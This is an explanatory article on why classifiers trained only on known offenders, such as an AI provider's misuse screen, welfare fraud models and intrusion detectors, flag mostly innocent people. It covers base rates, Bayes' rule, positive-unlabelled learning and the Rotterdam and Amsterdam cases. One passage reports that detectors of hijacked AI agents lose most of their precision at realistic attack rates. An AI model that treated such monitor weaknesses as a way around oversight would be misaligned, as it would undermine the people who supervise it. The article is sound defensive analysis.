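# False positives in classifiers trained only on known offenders

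## Why screening for rare offenders produces mostly false alarms

Screening for offenders means scoring everyone in a large population and flagging those whose records look most like wrongdoing. Card companies screen purchases for fraud, security agencies screen travellers, and AI companies screen accounts for misuse. Many of these organisations have a list of people they have caught but none of people they have cleared, because they rarely investigate someone just to confirm that the person is harmless. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually by giving each one a score. When trained only on known offenders, it learns their traits and scores everyone else by how closely they match. When offenders are rare, most of the people it flags are innocent. Part of the reason applies to any search for something rare, and the rest is that the training list contains only known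 offenders.

Suppose an AI provider has ten million accounts and has banned 300 of them for one serious kind of misuse, such as writing malware with its model. Its staff suspect that other users are doing the same, so they train a classifier on the 300 banned accounts, run it over all ten million and review the accounts with the highest scores. All figures about this provider are illustrative.

The 300 accounts are *known offenders*, meaning they have been confirmed, or are officially treated, as having done what the screen looks for. The others are *unlabelled*, meaning only that they are not on the list. Nearly all belong to innocent people, but a few belong to offenders nobody has caught. Some of the innocent people have a lot in common with the 300. For example, a security researcher might ask the model about malware they analyse for work, or a student might use the same cheap hosting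 company as a criminal gang. A non-offender who shares contacts, devices, payment methods, places or lines of work with offenders is an *affiliate*. Affiliates tend to make up a far larger share of false alarms than of non-offenders.

### Counting the flags

Suppose 1,000 of the ten million accounts are offenders, including the 300. The *base rate*, also called the prevalence or class prior, is the share of the screened population who are offenders, which here is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The system flags every account whose score passes a *threshold*. *Recall* is the share of offenders that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-offenders that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose the system has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which most people would consider good for a classifier.

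A classifier that flags 90% of 1,000 offenders and 1% of 9,999,000 non-offenders produces 900 true flags and 99,990 false ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who are offenders, is 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 people it flags are non-offenders.

Bayes' rule is the same count written for any population. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of everyone screened, a fraction π × r are offenders with a flag, and a fraction (1 − π) × f are non-offenders with a flag. Precision is the offenders' fraction divided by the total:

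precision = (π × r) / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

Recall is the probability that an offender is flagged, while precision is the probability that a flagged account belongs to an offender. People who hear that "the screen catches 90% of offenders" readily conclude that a flagged account is 90% likely to belong to an offender. This inference ignores π, an error that psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

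The rule is easier to use in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same thing as a probability of one in five. Dividing the offenders' fraction by the non-offenders' fraction gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (recall / false positive rate)

where the prior odds are the odds that an account is an offender before anyone looks at its score, and the posterior odds are the odds once it has a flag. The ratio in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more common a piece of evidence is among offenders than among non-offenders. Here it is 90. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

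So the flag is strong evidence. It multiplies the odds by ninety, and ninety times a very small number is still a small number.

### How low the false positive rate has to go

For half of all flags to be correct, the posterior odds must be 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9,999. At 90% recall, the false positive rate must then be about 0.009%, or one in every 11,000 innocent accounts. The table holds the illustrative provider's true flags at 900 and varies only the false positive rate.

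| False positive rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.009% | about 900 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90% |

Better recall barely improves precision. If the screen caught all 1,000 offenders at a 1% false positive rate, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

A rule that requires many separate coincidences before it raises a flag can still flag more innocent people than offenders. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) gives the example of a system that watches 1,000 attributes, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But a real system may flag anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person has a 0.0226%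 chance of doing that. In a city of one million innocent people, about 226 would be flagged. Over the provider's ten million accounts, the same rule would flag about 2,260 innocent people, more than twice the number of offenders.

### Psychological tests, intrusion alarms and bail

In 1954, Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide to show the limits on predicting any infrequent event. The classic statement of this argument is *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, in which Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied it to the tests that clinical psychologists used for diagnosis. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. Meehl and Rosen held that a test is useful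 only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, and complained that test publications "virtually never reported" base rates.

The provider's screen fails that standard. It misses 100 offenders and wrongly flags 99,990 innocent accounts, for a total of 100,090 mistakes. Clearing every account would produce only 1,000. But the standard is harsh because it treats a missed offender and a false flag as equally bad.

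*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the base-rate argument to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detected only 70%, the share of real alarms would fall to 58%. With perfect detection but a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share would be about 2%, and Axelsson wrote that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". This was a conjecture based on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiment on security staff. In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, detectors that looked for unusual behaviour mostly had false alarm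 rates at least ten times too high, but a few systems came close to the required rate.

Courts face a milder form of the problem, because the outcomes they try to predict are less rare. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates that for a tool's "high risk" label to be right half the time, the tool needs a likelihood ratio of 9 at a base rate of 10%, about 32 at 3%, and 99 at 1%. American pretrial tools face base rates of 2% to 5% for violent re-arrest, and Pollanen estimates their likelihood ratios at roughly 2 to 6. Calibration, which rescales scores to match observed frequencies so that about 20% of the cases scored 20% are offenders, cannot close this gap. It changes people's scores but keeps their order, so the likelihood ratio at each cutoff is unchanged. For the provider, calibrated scores would average 0.9% across the flagged accounts, which is useful to know but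 does not help find more offenders.

Evaluations often miss this problem because their test sets contain so many offenders. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email or payments). In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal sessions, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks. One of the detectors they trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal session, so it does not depend on the base rate. With attacks at 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. By Bayes' rule, its precision at the same threshold would be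 about 80% on a test set that was half attacks.

### What training only on known offenders adds

Everything so far would apply even if the provider had a perfect sample of guilty and innocent accounts to learn from. Instead, it has 300 guilty accounts and many others whose status is unknown. Machine-learning researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits the method with making the base rate explicit where nobody has observed any negatives, but that does not mean the base rate is known.

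The figure of 1,000 offenders was an assumption. The provider knows only that there are at least 300. If there are exactly 300, a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 0.27%. If there are 10,000, its precision is 8.3%, about thirty times higher. Yet the screen would flag about 100,300 accounts in the first case and 108,900 in the second, a difference of less than a tenth, so staff would have little chance of telling from the number of flags how many offenders there are.

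The list is also biased, because it includes only offenders who were caught. Suppose a filter that searches for certain words caught most of the 300. The provider can hold back 60 of them, train on the other 240, and find that the screen catches 54 of the 60. That is 90% recall, but mainly on offenders who use those words. The 700 uncaught offenders may have escaped because they write differently, and recall could be far lower for them.

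Precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, which the provider can't measure without people known to be innocent, and it has none. If staff cleared 1,000 accounts by hand and the screen flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, far above the 0.009% the provider needs.

### When a flag that is usually wrong is still worth having

The standard reply is that flags can be useful even if most of them are wrong, depending on what happens after an account is flagged. A reviewer who opened the provider's accounts at random would read 10,000 on average to find one offender, compared with 112 if they opened only flagged accounts. At five minutes each, reviewing all 100,890 flags would take five people about a year, which a large company may consider worthwhile to find 900 offenders.

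In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), Schneier argued that screening card purchases works because thieves spend in recognisable ways, fraud affected about 1% of American cards each year, and a false alarm requires only a phone call to the cardholder. For terrorism, Schneier assumed ten plots among a trillion events a year. A 1% false positive rate would then produce a billion false alarms for every plot, and each alarm would require an investigation. Pollanen also limits the argument about courts to decisions such as detention, where the tool's output affects one person's liberty, and leaves room for prediction that serves milder measures or general planning. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a detector is useless if everyone ignores it, and proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal.

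The reply is sound if review is "cheap and harmless", but that condition is hard to meet. When staff read private conversations, they intrude on the account holder's privacy even if they find nothing wrong. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) lists what mass screening puts at risk for wrongly flagged travellers: privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and access to an effective legal remedy. If the provider skipped the review and suspended every flagged account, 99,990 innocent people would lose their service. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already bans accounts on a large scale. Between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because the bans cover breaches of its terms and regional rules as well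 as misuse, and far fewer people appealed than lost accounts.

A more technical reply is to screen in stages. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, answered critics of a proposed American counter-terrorism system who had only multiplied a population by an error rate. One critique, from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, estimated that the system would wrongly identify three million citizens a year. It added up monthly screenings as if each month's errors fell on new people. Jensen and colleagues thought this could overstate the total as much as tenfold, because a classifier tends to misidentify the same people every month. They simulated a system that ranked everyone on basic data and gathered more records only around those ranked in the top 2%. It reached moderately high accuracy while using complete records on about a tenth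 of the population.

The odds form shows why screening in stages can work. Suppose the provider runs a second check on its flagged accounts, again with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the second check's errors are independent of the first's. The odds rise from 1:111 to about 0.8:1, and precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the second check misses another 90 offenders. This gain depends on the errors being independent. Jensen and colleagues made a similar assumption, that first-stage errors are unrelated to who is linked to whom, and called it "almost certainly false for many specific cases", since linked people resemble each other in many innocent ways. If the provider's first check flagged a security researcher for asking about malware, and the second check also uses questions about malware, it will flag the researcher too. Among accounts like that one, the second check has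 a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

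## How a model learns from known offenders and an unlabelled crowd

The simplest form of PU learning is to treat everyone not on the list as innocent and train an ordinary classifier. Machine-learning researchers call this the naive method, and many of the more careful methods correct it.

### What the naive score measures

Suppose the AI provider hides the labels of 100 of its 300 banned accounts so that it can test the model on them later. (All figures about the provider are still illustrative.) The training data then contain 200 listed accounts and 9,999,800 unlabelled ones. If there are 1,000 offenders in total, 800 of them go into training marked as innocent.

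Write x for an account's record, meaning everything about it that the provider feeds into the model. The naive model estimates P(listed | x), the probability that an account with this record is on the list. The provider wants P(offender | x), the probability that it belongs to an offender. To be on the list, an account must belong to an offender and the provider must have caught that offender, so

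P(listed | x) = P(offender | x) × P(listed | offender, x)

Suppose 1,000 accounts share the same record and 10 of them are listed. A well-fitted naive model scores all 1,000 at 1%. That is the correct share of listed accounts in the group, but the group could contain 10, 50 or 500 offenders.

Hidden offenders make up only 0.008% of the unlabelled accounts, but their rarity does not reduce the error in the score. If the provider has listed one offender in five, naive scores for the kinds of record offenders have are on average five times too low, however many innocent accounts the crowd contains.

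### Dividing by the label frequency

The usual correction comes from 2008, when Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to recover one probability from the other. It relies on an assumption called *selected completely at random* (SCAR): every offender is equally likely to be on the list. P(listed | offender, x) is then the same for every record. It equals the *label frequency*, c, which is the share of all offenders who are on the list. Rearranging gives

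P(offender | x) = P(listed | x) / c

The table applies this to the provider's 200 listed accounts and to the group whose listing probability is 1%.

| Label frequency c | Offenders implied | P(offender \| x) for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 100% |

Changing c from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the probability that an account is an offender from 5% to 50%, though the accounts are the same. These figures include the ten accounts already on the list. For the other 990, the probability is 4.0% if c is 0.2 and 49.5% if c is 0.02.

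The correction divides every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change, and staff who review the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts will review the same ones with or without it. The correction matters when someone reads the score as a probability or sets a rule such as "suspend anyone above 50%". Under SCAR, a perfectly fitted naive score can never exceed c, so with c at 0.2 that rule would suspend nobody. Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, describe a condition under which the naive classifier still makes the right decisions at a 50% cutoff. Whenever a record is more likely than not to belong to an offender, an offender with that record must have at least an even chance of being listed, and a higher chance still if the record is ambiguous. A provider that has caught a fifth of its offenders falls far short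 of this condition.

### Why the data don't settle how many offenders there are

The provider can count that 0.002% of accounts are on its list. That share is the base rate multiplied by c, and the provider knows neither factor. A short list could mean that there are few offenders or that the provider rarely catches them. For this reason, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) calls estimating the base rate from such data an ill-defined problem.

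The data do rule out some answers. No probability can exceed 100%, so if 10% of the accounts with some kind of record are on the list, c must be at least 0.1 and there can be at most 2,000 offenders. The highest possible value of c is 1, which would mean that the list is complete and there are only 200 offenders. Choosing a figure between 200 and 2,000 requires an assumption about people whom nobody has investigated.

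Bekker and Davis set out four assumptions that researchers use for this. The strongest is that the records of offenders and innocent people never overlap. A weaker one is that some combination of recorded attributes occurs only among offenders, so the share of people with that combination who are on the list is c. A looser version allows any function of the record to pick out a group made up only of offenders. The weakest, *irreducibility*, requires only that the innocent population contain no subgroup whose records follow the same distribution as the offenders'.

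Even the irreducibility assumption can fail for affiliates. Suppose all 200 listed accounts fall among 2,000 accounts with much the same record. All 2,000 might belong to offenders, or 1,000 might belong to offenders and the other 1,000 to security researchers who ask the model the same things about malware. The training data would look identical in both cases. An estimator that assumes irreducibility would settle on the first, setting c (the share of offenders who are listed) at 0.1. If the second were true, it would give every researcher a corrected score of 100% instead of the correct 50%.

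The simplest estimator of c has a similar fault. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes Elkan and Noto's estimator as the average predicted listing probability over the listed offenders. This average equals c if every listed offender has a record that only offenders have. Suppose instead that half of the provider's 1,000 offenders have such records and the other half share theirs with affiliates, in a group where 5% are offenders. If c is 20%, the listing probabilities are 20% for the first kind of record and 1% for the second, and the average over the list is 10.5%. The provider would estimate that it has about 1,900 offenders, and would score the affiliates at 9.5% instead of 5%.

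Newer estimators are more accurate, but not nearly accurate enough for a problem this rare. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compared nine estimators on eleven data sets in which SCAR held and positives made up between 10% and 76% of the examples. Elkan and Noto's method missed the true base rate by 27 percentage points on average, and the best method missed it by 8. Among ten million accounts, an 8-point error is 800,000 accounts. The errors would presumably shrink with the base rate, but they would have to shrink several hundredfold just to be as small as the base rate the provider is trying to estimate.

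Nor can the provider count its flags and work backwards. dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, show that a raw count of flags gives the wrong prevalence unless missed offenders and false flags happen to cancel out. The usual adjustment is

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The screen in the first section flagged 1.0089% of accounts, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Given these figures, the formula correctly returns 0.01%, or 1,000 offenders. But if the provider had put the false positive rate at 0.99%, the formula would return about 2,100 offenders, and at 1.01% it would return a negative number. Labelling a random sample by hand would avoid the circularity, but offenders are too rare for that to be practical.

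### Counting mistakes without any known innocents

Dividing by c repairs a model's scores after training. Another family of methods puts the correction into training itself, by changing the quantity that the model minimises. With full labels, that quantity could be the share of accounts the model gets wrong. Keeping π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, it is

mistakes = π × (1 − r) + (1 − π) × f

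The first term counts missed offenders and the second counts innocent people with a flag. The provider can't measure f, but it can measure U, the share of all accounts that the screen flags. Some of those flags fall on offenders, a share π × r of all accounts, and the rest are false. So (1 − π) × f equals U − π × r, and

mistakes = π × (1 − r) + U − π × r

The first term still penalises missed offenders, using the known offenders to represent all of them. U penalises every flag as if it were false. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that comes from flagging offenders.

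For the first section's screen, the three terms give 100 + 100,890 − 900 = 100,090 mistakes, the same number found earlier by counting innocent accounts directly. This works only if π is right and the listed offenders are a fair sample.

Coudray and colleagues credit the approach to work by du Plessis in 2014. In the notation of Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, it reads

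R = π × R⁺(positives) − π × R⁻(positives) + R⁻(unlabelled)

where R⁺ is the average penalty for a score that is too low for an offender, and R⁻ the average penalty for one that is too high for an innocent person. Training needs penalties that change smoothly with the score, but the logic is the same as with the counts. Statisticians call the estimator *unbiased*, because over many samples it averages out to the true risk.

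On a single training set it can go badly wrong. Suppose a large neural network simply memorises the 200 listed accounts and flags nobody else. Its recall on the list is 100%, so the formula refunds 1,000 flags, but the network raised only 200. The estimated number of innocent people flagged is therefore minus 800, and training has found a way to make the total lower than zero without learning anything about offenders. Kiryo and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting on all four of their benchmark data sets. Their fix, the *non-negative risk estimator*, puts a floor under the part that stands for innocent people:

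R = π × R⁺(positives) + max{0, R⁻(unlabelled) − π × R⁻(positives)}

Whenever that part falls below zero on a batch of training data, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. This removed the overfitting in the paper's experiments.

Both formulas include the base rate, π, which somebody has to supply. To minimise the number of mistakes, the screen flags a record when its estimated P(offender | x) is above 50%, and that estimate is proportional to π. If the provider enters 10,000 offenders when there are 1,000, every estimate is ten times too high, and the trained screen flags some kinds of record even though only about 5% of the people with them are offenders. If the provider instead entered fewer than 500, no estimate could reach 50% and the ideal screen would flag nobody.

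Kiryo and colleagues also tested wrong base rates, which seem to have done much less harm in their experiments. They gave the method values between 80% and 120% of the true rate. Underestimates generally hurt more than overestimates, and on three of the four data sets an overestimate of 10% or 20% gave the best result, apparently because it further reduced overfitting. But positives made up 40% to 50% of their examples, and nobody who screens for rare offenders can expect to know the base rate to within 20%.

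The formula requires U, the unlabelled pool, to include everyone, even the people on the list, but many developers first remove the listed cases from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that this degraded several well-known methods and that putting the listed cases back fixed the problem. On one image data set, the accuracy of the unbiased estimator rose from 80% to 86%. For the provider, removing the 200 listed accounts lowers the base rate in the pool from 0.01% to 0.008%. If the formula still used 0.01%, then for a screen that caught 90% of offenders and wrongly flagged only 100 people, the estimated number of false flags would be minus 80.

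### Two-step and one-class methods

Two-step methods avoid needing the base rate by first looking for people who are very probably innocent. In the "spy" version, the developer hides some known offenders (the spies) in the unlabelled crowd and trains a naive model. Any unlabelled person who scores lower than every spy counts as a *reliable negative*. The second step trains an ordinary classifier on the known offenders and the reliable negatives. Bekker and Davis note that this assumes the two classes are well separated, and that the set of spies becomes unreliable when there are too few labelled cases. The reliable negatives are also the people least like offenders, so they won't include affiliates such as a security researcher who asks about malware. Unless the second step brings such people back in, the classifier never gets an example of an innocent person who looks like an offender.

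One-class methods ignore the crowd. They draw a boundary around the known offenders and score everyone by how far inside or outside it they fall. This makes sense when it is infeasible to collect examples of everything else. For example, dos Reis and colleagues describe a sensor that counts malaria mosquitoes but may pick up any of millions of other insect species. But a likelihood ratio compares how common a trait is among offenders with how common it is among innocent people, and a one-class model has only the first frequency. If 80% of the provider's listed accounts pay by card, the model may count card payment as a point of resemblance, even if 80% of innocent customers also pay by card. An unlabelled crowd, even with some hidden offenders in it, would show that card payment doesn't distinguish the two groups.

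### When some offenders are likelier to be listed

All the corrections so far assume SCAR, and real lists seldom satisfy it, because investigators look harder at some people than at others. The more general assumption is *selected at random* (SAR), which lets an offender's chance of being listed depend on their record. That chance is the *listing propensity*, e(x), and it takes the place of c:

P(offender | x) = P(listed | x) / e(x)

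Suppose the provider's 1,000 offenders are split evenly between two groups of 10,000 accounts each. One group writes in a language the provider's word filter covers, and the other doesn't. The provider has caught 36% of the offenders in the first group and 4% of those in the second.

| | Filtered language | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| Listed offenders | 180 | 20 |
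| P(listed \| x) | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Score after dividing by c = 0.2 | 9% | 1% |
| Score after dividing by the group's own e(x) | 5% | 5% |

The provider has the right c, since 200 of 1,000 offenders are listed, but the scores are still wrong. The 9,500 innocent people in the heavily investigated group score almost twice what they should, and nine times as much as innocent people in the other group. Under SCAR, a wrong value of c would not change the ranking. Here the ranking is wrong too, so reviewing the highest-scoring people means reviewing the group that the provider was already investigating heavily.

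Training with the risk estimators has the same problem. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) derives the size of the bias as π times the covariance, across offenders, between e(x)/c and the difference between the two penalties. In the example, a screen that flags all of the first group and none of the second catches 180 of the 200 listed offenders, so its recall appears to be 90%, but it catches only 500 of all 1,000 offenders. The estimated number of mistakes is 9,200, and the true number is 10,000. More data would not close that gap, because the bias comes from how offenders came to be listed. Changing the penalty function would not fix it either.

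Unequal listing doesn't always harm innocent people. Offenders whose records resemble innocent ones may be less likely to be listed, a pattern Bekker and Davis call the *probabilistic gap*. If so, dividing by c gives scores that are too low for ambiguous records, which include those of most affiliates, but still ranks the records in the right order. A screen built on such a list would miss more offenders but wrongly flag fewer of the innocent people who resemble them.

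If the provider knew e(x), it could correct for it. It might know part of it, for instance from records of which filters ran on which accounts. When nobody knows e(x), Bekker and Davis describe the problem as ill-defined in the same way as before, because an unlabelled person may be unlikely to be an offender or may be an offender who was unlikely to be caught. The provider can instead assume that the propensity depends on only a few known attributes, such as language, and treat each group as a separate SCAR problem. Each group then needs its own kind of record that only offenders have. Their example is a "buy" button, which identifies a web page as commercial whatever else is on it, but few kinds of misuse have such a clear marker.

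Bekker and Davis's own method, SAR-EM, alternates between two models. One estimates who is an offender, the other estimates each offender's propensity to be listed, and each uses the other's latest estimates. This process can settle on a solution in which every offender is already on the list, which fits the data perfectly. Bekker and Davis therefore lower the estimated propensities slightly in every round. This built-in preference assumes that there are more offenders to find. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* tries to avoid estimating propensities, but it relies on another assumption about how positives get their labels.

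### Testing whether the list is a fair sample

A developer can check for some violations of SCAR with the test in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024). Under SCAR, listed offenders' records should look like those of offenders in general. Nobody knows who all the offenders are, so the test first estimates the full set. For the provider, it would train a naive model, take the 800 highest-scoring unlabelled accounts and add them to the 200 listed ones. It would then draw 300 random lists from these 1,000 accounts, giving each account a 20% chance of selection, and measure how much each list differs from the full set. The test rejects SCAR if the real list's difference from the full set is larger than that of 95% of the random lists.

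Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference on seven real data sets. Two kept the rate of false rejections within the intended 5% throughout, and of those they recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature in turn. Its power to detect real bias varied widely. When the chance of being listed rose from 50% to 73% as a single feature went from zero to one, the test detected the bias between 24% and 100% of the time, depending on the data set. With a steeper dependence, it detected the bias at least 57% of the time. When the chance depended on a combination of features instead, detection on one data set fell to 6%, barely above the false rejection rate. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a list is fair, especially a short list, because power grew with the amount of data.

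The test also needs the base rate as an input. If that figure is too high, the stand-in set includes too many innocent people and the test rejects SCAR too often. The trials used label frequencies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With a base rate of one in 10,000, the provider's 800 highest-scoring accounts would probably be mostly innocent even if its guess of 1,000 offenders were right. A model trained on the list picks the stand-ins, so offenders who escaped by looking nothing like the listed ones are the least likely to be picked. The test also can't detect bias that depends on something the provider never recorded.

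### Results with rare positives and biased lists

Recent comparisons show that PU methods can clearly improve on the naive method, though under much easier conditions than the provider's. Zavitsanos and Paliouras used 14 data sets in which 1% to 14% of the examples were positive. They hid some of the positives at random, so SCAR held, and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.06 on average. With a quarter of the positives labelled, a standard tree-based classifier trained by the naive method scored 0.22, and the best PU methods scored 0.52. The tree-based classifier scored 0.65 when every label was available.

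Because SCAR preserves the order of cases, the naive method should have ranked them as well as the other methods did, provided it estimated P(listed | x) accurately. It couldn't do that with only a few dozen labelled positives. The shortage also hurt the more sophisticated methods. A five-layer neural network trained with the non-negative estimator scored only 0.12, while tree-based models trained with the same estimator scored 0.43. Even the rarest positives in this comparison were a hundred times as common as the provider's offenders.

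The mathematical guarantees are also too loose to be useful at such low base rates. Kiryo and colleagues prove a limit on the error in their estimate of the risk, and the limit shrinks as the list and the crowd grow. With 200 listed accounts, ten million in the crowd and the correct base rate, the limit at roughly 95% confidence is about 4,500 mistakes in either direction. Flagging nobody would lead to only 1,000 mistakes. The limit is a worst case and the actual error should usually be much smaller, but the proof does not guarantee that the provider's trained screen is better than having none.

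Published results may also overstate how well PU methods work. Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU algorithms under the same conditions and found that none was best overall and some of the early, simple ones did well. They also found that many earlier papers had chosen model settings using labelled negatives, which the intended users of PU methods don't have. When Wang and colleagues chose the settings using only positive and unlabelled data, most algorithms lost a few points of accuracy. One fell from 82% to 50%, no better than chance on a test set that was half positives.

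Those tests again assumed SCAR. In *PU classification under Non-SCAR*, Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026) broke this assumption in 13 real data sets and an artificial one by making the chance of a label depend on the features that varied most. A method that estimates c under SCAR gave stable results but did not consistently beat methods that use clustering to find reliable negatives. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski conclude that SCAR-based methods may lose their advantage when the assumption fails. The spy method rarely performed best. The naive method was often competitive at ranking cases, particularly when most positives had labels.

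They also added artificial positives, made by blending labelled ones, to make up for the shortage. With 30% of positives labelled, this raised the clustering method's AUROC by 7.7% when the labels were a random sample of the positives and by 2.1% when they were not. Blending known offenders can't produce the kinds of offender that the list leaves out.

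## How people come to be labelled as offenders

Before an organisation puts someone on a list of known offenders, it has to investigate them, judge the evidence strong enough, and decide that what they did belongs in the category it is looking for. A model trained on the list learns the effects of these three decisions as well as how offenders behave. Two Dutch cities' welfare fraud models and the US terrorism watchlist are useful examples of how this happens because outsiders have obtained unusually detailed records of each.

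### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed the model for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city gave them the model and its code and, by accident, the training data. The model turned 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on their appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to produce documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators come into their homes, go through the laundry and count toothbrushes.

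According to PS News (2023), the training data came from 12,707 past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". So Rotterdam, unlike the AI provider in the earlier sections, had data on people it had investigated and cleared. But it had picked only some of the people it investigated at random. It investigated others after anonymous tips, or as part of "theme" investigations of whole groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city picked at random.

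This gap makes the scores too high. Suppose the rule-breakers and the cleared people in the data were each typical of their group. If someone scored 50%, their record would not be evidence either way, and the real probability that they had broken a rule would be 21%. The order of the scores would still be right, so the city would investigate the same 1,000 people.

The order can also be wrong if the city selected different groups in different ways. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, so a representative data set would have included about 880 of them, but Rotterdam's had only 52. Age influenced the score more than any other fact, and being young raised it. Braun and colleagues don't know how the city chose those 52. If it investigated young people mainly after a convincing tip, most of the 52 may well have broken a rule, and the model would have linked the rule-breaking to their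 youth rather than to the tips.

The "fraud" label was also broad. Welfare recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city said it wanted to find unreported changes quickly, before people received too much or too little money. Someone who reported a new flatmate late could presumably get the same label as someone who had hidden a job for years.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means its hit rate was 1.5 times the random sample's 21%, about 32% of the people it picked had broken a rule and 68% had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve for Braun and colleagues, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the model was clearly weak. It was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people when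 their records showed poor rather than good Dutch and were otherwise identical. Braun and colleagues never received the fraud labels for individuals, so they couldn't check whether groups such as people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often.

The city changed the model's variables four times and still could not remove the bias. It stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not find out whether the model had flagged them. By then, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

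### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications using 15 facts, and its designers left out gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label, "investigation worthy", was a judgement that the city admitted was open to interpretation. To some extent, then, the model was learning what made city staff suspicious.

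More than half of the cases used to train Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, were labelled as deserving investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In their normal work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, and an advisory council that included welfare recipients estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In training data that were half positive, that score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If 7% of real applications deserved investigation, an application at the cutoff would have had only about a 9% chance of deserving it. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cutoff was probably too low, and noted that the city could easily have raised it.

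The bias was harder to fix. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged almost twice as large a share of all applicants with a non-Western nationality as of those with a Western one. Measuring the share of flags that were wrong could give the opposite result. In one set of results for the first model, 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

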